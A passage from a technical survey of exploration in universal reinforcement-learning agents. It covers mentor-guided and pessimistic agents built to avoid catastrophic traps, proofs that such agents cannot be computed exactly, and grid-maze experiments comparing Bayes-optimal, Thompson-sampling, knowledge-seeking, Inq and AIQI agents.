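Inq presses the red button because the result would be informative. Mentee instead hands control to the mentor, sees that the mentor never presses the button, and eventually predicts this with confidence. It then expects to learn nothing more from deferring, and its curiosity does not lead it to find out what the button does.

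With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right) \ge 0$$

The first result holds because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, as for Inq. When little remains, Mentee's mixture $\xi$ correctly predicts the results of following the mentor. By on-policy convergence, it also predicts the results of Mentee's own policy. Hence

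$$V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu} \approx V^{\text{mentor}}_{\xi} \le V^{*}_{\xi} \approx V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}$$

The theorem gives no rate, and it assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on Mentee's lists, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the effective horizon is bounded.

It also does not guarantee safety. Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but when it acts for itself it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it gives the red button a 55% chance of leading to heaven, it will press the button. Seeing the mentor avoid the button will not change that estimate, because Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment.

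This guarantee, too, compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current history. If Mentee destroys itself, the mentor could do no better from that point, so the guarantee holds trivially. Plaut and colleagues group this result with other guarantees that measure performance relative to the agent's past errors. Their own regret measure instead runs the mentor separately from the same starting point, so an agent that enters hell while the mentor goes to heaven loses nearly all the available reward.

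### Mentee in a grid full of traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Once the agent entered a trap, it received a reward of $-30$ at every step from then on. An agent that steps onto ten unexplored cells, ignoring the danger, has about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

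The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered $15^{100}$ possible mentor policies, because in each of the 100 cells the mentor might choose uniformly among any non-empty set of the four directions. All the agents used an approximate planner that looked six steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99.

Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. It could have done better, because its probability of deferring fell slowly and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

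The experiment shows that a cautious but aimless mentor can be enough for an agent to learn to behave better than the mentor. The comparison is uneven, though, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew the traps. It also leaves out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it can't show how much the mentor helps compared with simply accepting that exploration stops early. The 20 simulations used a single random seed, although Cohen and colleagues found similar results with several others.

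### Pessimism about the unprecedented

To make the agent safe when it acts for itself, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how it chooses. Their agent takes its most probable hypotheses until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

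This reverses the optimistic agent's rule.

Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that the red button does nothing, 6% to heaven and 4% to destruction. Pressing has an expected value of 0.51, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses. With $\beta = 0.95$, the first two hypotheses cover 96%, so the pessimist ignores destruction and has no reason to avoid the button. With $\beta = 0.97$, it has to include destruction, so the worst case for pressing is 0 and the agent does not press the button.

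A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it too needs a mentor. At each step it samples one hypothesis about the environment and another about the mentor, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. The agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

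The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment in which every reward is 0 once event $E$ has occurred. As long as $E$ has not occurred, no observation can count against $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. If $\mu_E$ is among the hypotheses the pessimist considers, the worst case for causing $E$ is 0, so the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is therefore at most

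$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$.

The event $E$ only has to be simple enough for a program to check within the computing limits that define the agent's hypotheses. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that it is bad. This protection is much stronger than Mentee's, but it requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true environment before it takes over.

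The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a pessimist would also avoid causing an unprecedented success unless the mentor had done so first. It can still outperform the mentor in familiar ways. If the mentor tosses a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of hypotheses.

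*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, a 2026 successor, gets a similar effect without a worst-case calculation. The agent maximises expected reward, but its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $L = 100$, suppose a new action has a 99% chance of leading to reward 1 forever and a 1% chance of leading to $-100$ forever. The action's value is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, so an agent that already gets 0.5 doesn't take it. If even the best available policy has a value of $-1$ or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

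The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentors are in control for about 19% of the time around step one million and about 3% around step one billion. Unlike the 2020 design, this one comes with a rate for how often the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor, which is only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, or slightly more. As with Mentee, this comparison starts from the agent's own history, so safety requires the separate theorem that any sufficiently simple unprecedented event happens first under a mentor's control.

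### Delegation with a regret bound

The guarantee for Kosoy's agent counts losses from the beginning. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The agent works like a Thompson sampler with a safety check. It draws a hypothesis about both the environment and the advisor, and follows the policy that is optimal under it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current situation. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

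Here, unlike for Mentee, the advisor's behaviour is evidence about danger. The advisor sometimes demonstrates the best action, so it would sometimes press the red button if the button led to heaven. The agent leaves the button alone as long as it considers it possible that the advisor would never press it. The advisor's demonstrations also mean the agent can approach optimal reward instead of merely matching the advisor.

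Kosoy measures the horizon by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows 1,000 times, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks by a factor of 10. The bound on the number of delegations grows about 10 times. The regret bound applies only to finite Markov decision processes and a finite number of hypotheses $N$, and it grows faster than $N^{3/2}$. With 10 hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who chooses well 10% of the time, and a small cost for reversible errors, the bound does not fall to 10% of the available reward until the horizon is about 550 billion steps, even ignoring an unspecified constant. The agent's settings also depend on the discount factor, so a longer horizon requires different settings as well as a longer run.

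This kind of guarantee is harder to obtain in more general settings. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require the total probability of catastrophe to approach the mentor's. This is much stricter than keeping the average risk low, since a risk of 0.1% per step leaves less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep querying its mentor at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. Mentee is consistent with this result only because it isn't guaranteed to avoid catastrophe.

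The solution is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be, and to assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Later work by Plaut and colleagues, which achieves sublinear regret even though mistakes can be permanent, relies on the same assumptions. It requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something that does not exist.

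### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may not always be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs.

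If the reward is 1 at the familiar input and can drop by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, it is at least 0.5 at distance 5, but it could be $-9$ at distance 100. The agent can therefore experiment near familiar inputs and abstain further away. Liaw and Plaut prove that such an agent has sublinear regret when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

They also prove that an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if inputs can be far enough from the familiar one. If every input is very far away, at a distance that grows with the number of steps, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because any experiment may be disastrous and never experimenting may forfeit a reward of 1 at every step.

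Their positive result depends on danger increasing gradually with distance, so that small experiments warn of large losses. A universal agent can't assume this. Its hypotheses include environments where the first $n-1$ presses of a button are harmless and the $n$th is fatal, and others where the $n$th press leads to heaven.

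## Can these agents be computed, and how did approximations perform?

No computer can run an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic agents in a few lines.

### An environment that runs the agent's program

Suppose that a deterministic policy $\pi$ is computable. An environment can then run the program for $\pi$ on the history so far and reward only the actions that $\pi$ would not take:

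$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \neq \pi(h_{<t}) \\ 0 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}) \end{cases}$$

This environment is computable because $\pi$ is. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 0 at every step, while another agent could get 1 at every step by computing $\pi$'s action and taking a different one. The value gap therefore stays at 1 forever, so $\pi$ isn't even weakly optimal. The argument works for any discount function, but it doesn't apply to incomputable policies, because an environment that had to run one would be incomputable too.

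Lattimore and Hutter noted that their proof leaves open whether a program that tosses coins could be weakly optimal, because an environment can't predict a fair coin toss and so can't reliably avoid the agent's action. But *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* points out that a simple modification extends their result to randomised policies, at least for strong optimality.

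One such modification is to reward an action that the agent is unlikely to take. Suppose there are two actions. The environment runs the agent's program on different sequences of coin tosses until the sequences that produce an action cover 90% of the probability. It then rewards only the action with the smaller share so far. Even if the remaining 10% all goes to that action, the agent takes it with probability at most 55%. The agent's value is therefore at most 0.55, while the best possible value is 1. Randomising roughly halves the gap, but the gap is still at least 0.45 at every step, so the agent fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality.

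This argument, however, requires the environment to do at least as much computing as the agent. It doesn't apply if the agent considers only environments that respond within some time limit and takes longer than that to choose its own actions. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Inq, the agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, is computable if its list of hypotheses is finite.

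### Answers that eventually settle

A program may be able to approximate an agent that no program can run exactly. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer so that it converges to the right one. For example, a program can answer "Does this other program ever stop?" by outputting "no" while it runs the other program and switching to "yes" if that program stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one, but while the answer is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish limit computable functions from estimable ones, which meet the stronger condition that a program can compute an answer to any precision chosen in advance.

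Leike requires any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since an ordinary computer can't approach anything harder. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), AIXI doesn't meet this standard because of ties between actions. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of them may keep overtaking each other as they improve, so its choice of action may never settle. Either action would be fine, but the program can't establish that the two are tied. An agent that accepts any action within some $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time.

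Leike's thesis gives the following upper limits on how hard several agents are to compute. "One level harder" means that a program could approach the answer only with an oracle that identifies which programs stop.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | One level harder | Limit computable |
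| Knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon | One level harder | Limit computable |
| BayesExp | One level harder | Limit computable |

These results depend on the definition of value when the environment might end, as it does if a program stops producing output. Hutter's original definition counts only futures that go on forever, so an option that gives a reward of 1 for a billion steps before the environment ends has a value of 0. To evaluate such options, an agent has to know whether a program will produce output forever, and no limit-computable method can determine this in general. Leike also counts the reward received before the end, which makes the problem easier and gives an agent that actually maximises expected reward.

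Leike expects that BayesExp isn't limit computable, because it relies on exactly optimal plans for seeking both information and reward. His thesis therefore replaces them with approximate plans. At step $t$, the new agent's plan for seeking reward is within $2^{-t}$ of the best value under its mixture, and its plan for seeking information is within half the current exploration threshold of the best. The rule for when to explore stays the same, so exploration remains as rare as before, and the loss added by approximating the reward plan at other times goes to zero. The agent is limit computable and weakly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. This result requires a computable threshold, as well as the conditions on the threshold and horizon in the BayesExp theorem. Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson sampling also has a limit-computable version.

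This doesn't contradict the argument about environments that run the agent's program. Such an environment would have to give a reward immediately, but the program outputs only provisional answers, and the environment can't compute which one is final.

Anyone who wanted to use the agent would face the same problem. Suppose they let the program revise its answer a million times at each step and then act on the latest answer. This policy is computable, so there is a computable environment in which it fails at every step. The same is true of any other computable stopping rule. A working approximation of a universal agent therefore can't keep the agent's guarantee for all computable environments, and one has to test how well it performs.

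### A hidden reward in a maze

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues published the first experiments with most of these agents, using a maze on a 10-by-10 grid with a single reward dispenser. An agent started in the top left corner and could move in four directions or stand still. It observed only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. On the dispenser's tile, it had a 75% chance of receiving 100 points at each step. The dispenser looked like any other tile, so an agent could find it only by standing on it and receiving a reward. The best policy was to go there and stay, for an average of 75 points per step.

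To make the agents computable, Aslanides and colleagues greatly reduced the number of hypotheses the agents considered. In the simpler model, the agent knew everything except where the dispenser was, which left 100 hypotheses. Listing every possible maze would have been infeasible, because even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion. The second model, called the Dirichlet model, avoided this by keeping separate beliefs about each tile, so the agent could also be uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave rewards.

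The agents also couldn't consider every possible future, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and more often tries actions that have done well so far, using a score like that of UCB1. Each decision used 600 simulations of six steps. With five actions there are 15,625 six-step sequences, so the planner couldn't try most of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, these six steps carried less than 6% of the discount weight. The planning horizon also replaced the effective horizon in the exploration rules, so a Thompson sampler kept each hypothesis for only six steps, rather than the 230 needed to cover 90% of the weight.

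Aslanides and colleagues compared a Bayes-optimal agent with a Thompson sampler, three knowledge-seeking agents and an agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis it had not ruled out. They plotted learning curves averaged over 50 runs. Their survey also describes BayesExp, but these comparisons don't include it.

### When the planner can't see the reward

The Thompson sampler did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, with a low average reward that varied widely from run to run, even though it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the Bayes-optimal agent isn't. Aslanides and colleagues attribute much of this result to the planner. If a Thompson sampler draws a location for the dispenser that is more than six steps away, none of the plans it can consider reaches the reward. Even in a grid without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six moves of the starting corner, so at the start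 at least 72% of its draws are too far away to guide its planning.

The Bayes-optimal agent plans with all its hypotheses at once. As it rules out tiles, the remaining ones become more probable, and there are usually some nearby to try.

In a second comparison, both agents had a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per decision. The Thompson sampler could use this time more efficiently because it simulates only one hypothesis instead of the whole mixture. The gap between the agents narrowed, although neither exploration rule had changed.

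The planner also made the Bayes-optimal agent do worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it did so 75% of the time, even though the reliable dispenser should be easier to find. With the reliable dispenser, a single visit without a reward rules out a tile, which narrows the search, but the agent may soon rule out every tile within its six-step horizon and have no reward to plan for. With the unreliable dispenser, a tile keeps a quarter of its relative weight after one visit without a reward.

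### When the hypotheses decide the result

The list of possible locations disadvantaged the Thompson sampler in another way. Under each hypothesis, the best policy is to go to a particular tile and stay there. The sampler therefore waits on a tile until its six steps are up, even though a true dispenser has only a 6% chance of giving nothing twice in a row. A different list of hypotheses could have made the same exploration rule more efficient.

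The Bayes-optimal agent did significantly better with the Dirichlet model than with the list of locations. With the list, it knew there was only one dispenser, so it stayed there after finding it. With the Dirichlet model, it had more to learn and explored more of the maze, sometimes leaving a dispenser to look for a better one. But with either model, it had mostly stopped exploring by about step 150. In one 20-by-20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, as expected from the theory of Bayes-optimal agents.

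The agent that acted on the simplest remaining hypothesis clearly beat the Bayes-optimal agent when the dispenser always gave a reward. All the hypotheses were equally complex, so Aslanides and colleagues ordered them by tile, row by row from the top. The first agent therefore began with locations near its starting point, while the Bayes-optimal agent considered every location equally likely and often went deeper into the maze before checking the nearer tiles. The advantage came from this ordering and could have been reversed if the dispenser had been in the last row.

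The clearest evidence about exploration rules came from the knowledge-seeking agents, which had the same planner and hypotheses and differed only in their goals. Two of them sought observations they considered improbable. With the list of locations, they found the dispenser and stayed there, because its random payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered off at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze. Its lead was much larger with the Dirichlet model. In one run it found the dispenser around step 36, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. This agrees with the theoretical distinction between information and noise.

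### Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in 2019

Inq's designers ran a similar test two years later with the same software. They used 50 runs, a discount factor of 0.99 and again 600 simulations of six steps. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in mazes with one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In 10-by-10 mazes, all three performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp performed about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse.

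The designers again explain the difference by the planner's short horizon. When a Thompson sampler draws a location beyond that horizon, it acts randomly. In an open 20-by-20 grid, only 7% of the tiles are within six moves of a corner, so this happens far more often than in the smaller grid. Inq and BayesExp are better suited to a planner with a short horizon because they can find something to learn at the edge of the area they have explored, even if no reward is in sight. A planner that could look 40 steps ahead might remove much of the difference.

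The agents may also have had unequal amounts of computation. Inq considers expeditions of one to six steps, including those already under way, which gives 21 combinations of length and starting point. Its designers describe the approximation as running a separate search for each combination and another for reward, up to 22 searches per step. A Thompson sampler needs only one. In the 2017 experiments, giving each agent the same amount of time helped the Thompson sampler.

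These tests can't show whether Inq's stronger guarantee matters. In theory, Inq's value gap, unlike BayesExp's, goes to zero even if there is always something new to discover. But a small maze that never changes soon has little left to discover, and as the designers say, exploring it well is just a matter of visiting new places. The comparison also leaves out a Bayes-optimal agent, which had beaten Thompson sampling in 2017, so neither set of experiments shows that adding exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent increases its reward. The experiments also don't show how much harm exploration can do when mistakes are permanent, because these mazes had no traps, unlike the later grid for Mentee.

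### Predicting returns instead of the world

All these agents use most of their computation to plan with a model of the environment. AIQI, the agent by Kim and Lee that acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$, neither plans nor models the environment. It predicts the return of each available action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as usual. Unless it is acting at random, it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

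Like AIXI, AIQI predicts by Bayesian averaging, but its hypotheses are about returns instead of environments. A return is the discounted sum of the rewards from the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. AIQI can't calculate its most recent returns yet, because they include future rewards. It therefore alternates among $N$ predictors, where $N$ is at least $H$, and each predictor records a return only once every $N$ steps.

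The proof that AIQI's value gap eventually stays within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides this tolerance equally among five sources of error:

- random actions;
- rounding the returns;
- ignoring rewards after $H$ steps;
- looking only a limited number of steps ahead when comparing AIQI with the best policy;
- remaining errors in the predictions.

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a discount factor of 0.9, each source may contribute 0.01. The theorem then requires $M$ to be at least 2,000, $H$ at least 73 and $N$ at least 117, in addition to the earlier limit of 0.0005 on $\tau$. Each predictor therefore learns from only one return every 117 steps, or about 8,500 returns in a million steps.

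This shows why a fixed tolerance is easier to meet than exact convergence. Only the prediction errors shrink as the agent learns. The other four have a fixed size, so AIQI would have to keep changing its settings to remove them. Reducing $\tau$ would also make the prediction errors harder to control. With two actions, AIQI follows any given plan of $l$ steps with a probability of at least $(\tau/2)^l$. If its forecasts of its own future are off by at most $\beta$, its errors about that plan are at most about

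$$2\beta\left(\frac{2}{\tau}\right)^{l}$$

With $\tau$ fixed, this goes to zero as $\beta$ does. If $\tau$ also went to zero, the second factor would grow without limit, and on-policy convergence doesn't guarantee that $\beta$ shrinks fast enough to compensate. Even with $\tau$ fixed, the proof for the settings above uses plans of 45 steps, and its guarantee takes effect only once $\beta$ falls below about $10^{-162}$.

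### What AIQI's guarantee assumes

The theorem also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of its returns. These returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its own predictions, so satisfying this assumption is another version of the grain-of-truth problem. Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle, the device that lets programs reason about other programs that use the same oracle. AIQI's hypotheses then include every return predictor that a program with the oracle can compute to any desired precision.

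No computable version of AIQI can satisfy this assumption in every computable environment for a tolerance below 0.45. If the agent has two actions, some computable environment rewards the action it is less likely to take and keeps its gap at 0.45 or more. Its set of predictors therefore cannot include the correct one for its returns in that environment.

AIQI also makes poor use of another policy's experience. Suppose that taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, taking it first and then switching gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.1. An earlier policy sometimes started with action 1 but repeated it only 5% of the time. From this record, AIQI predicts an average reward of 0.05 for starting with action 1, so it starts with another action. An agent with a model of the environment could plan to take action 1 twice. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail this way even when a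 Bayes-optimal agent would act optimally after the same history. Letting a mentor explore first may therefore help AIQI less than it would help AIXI.

### AIQI in small games

Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, on three small tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a poker game with three cards, and a 4-by-4 grid. Its predictors used context-tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many models that predict the next bit from the bits just before it. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. MC-AIXI-CTW also uses context-tree weighting to model the environment, but plans by tree search.

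Over eight runs per task, AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks for the same limited computing time, because it chose its actions without a search. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. To keep the experiment manageable, they had shortened its runs to 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for AIQI-CTW, and reduced its simulations on the grid.

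The two agents also explored on different schedules in rock-paper-scissors. Both started with almost entirely random actions, but MC-AIXI-CTW's exploration rate fell ten times more slowly. When its learning period ended at step 5,000, its rate was still about 95%, while AIQI-CTW's was about 60%. Some of the difference in reward may come from these settings rather than from predicting returns directly.

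AIQI-CTW's settings are far from those in the theorem. It rounded returns to 9 levels in the two games and 13 on the grid. With 9 levels, the theorem can't guarantee a gap smaller than about 1.1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The experiments therefore don't test the guarantee, though they do show that predicting returns can save computation on small tasks. They also don't compare exploration methods, since both agents explored by acting at random. Kim and Lee name Thompson sampling as another possible replacement for the random actions.
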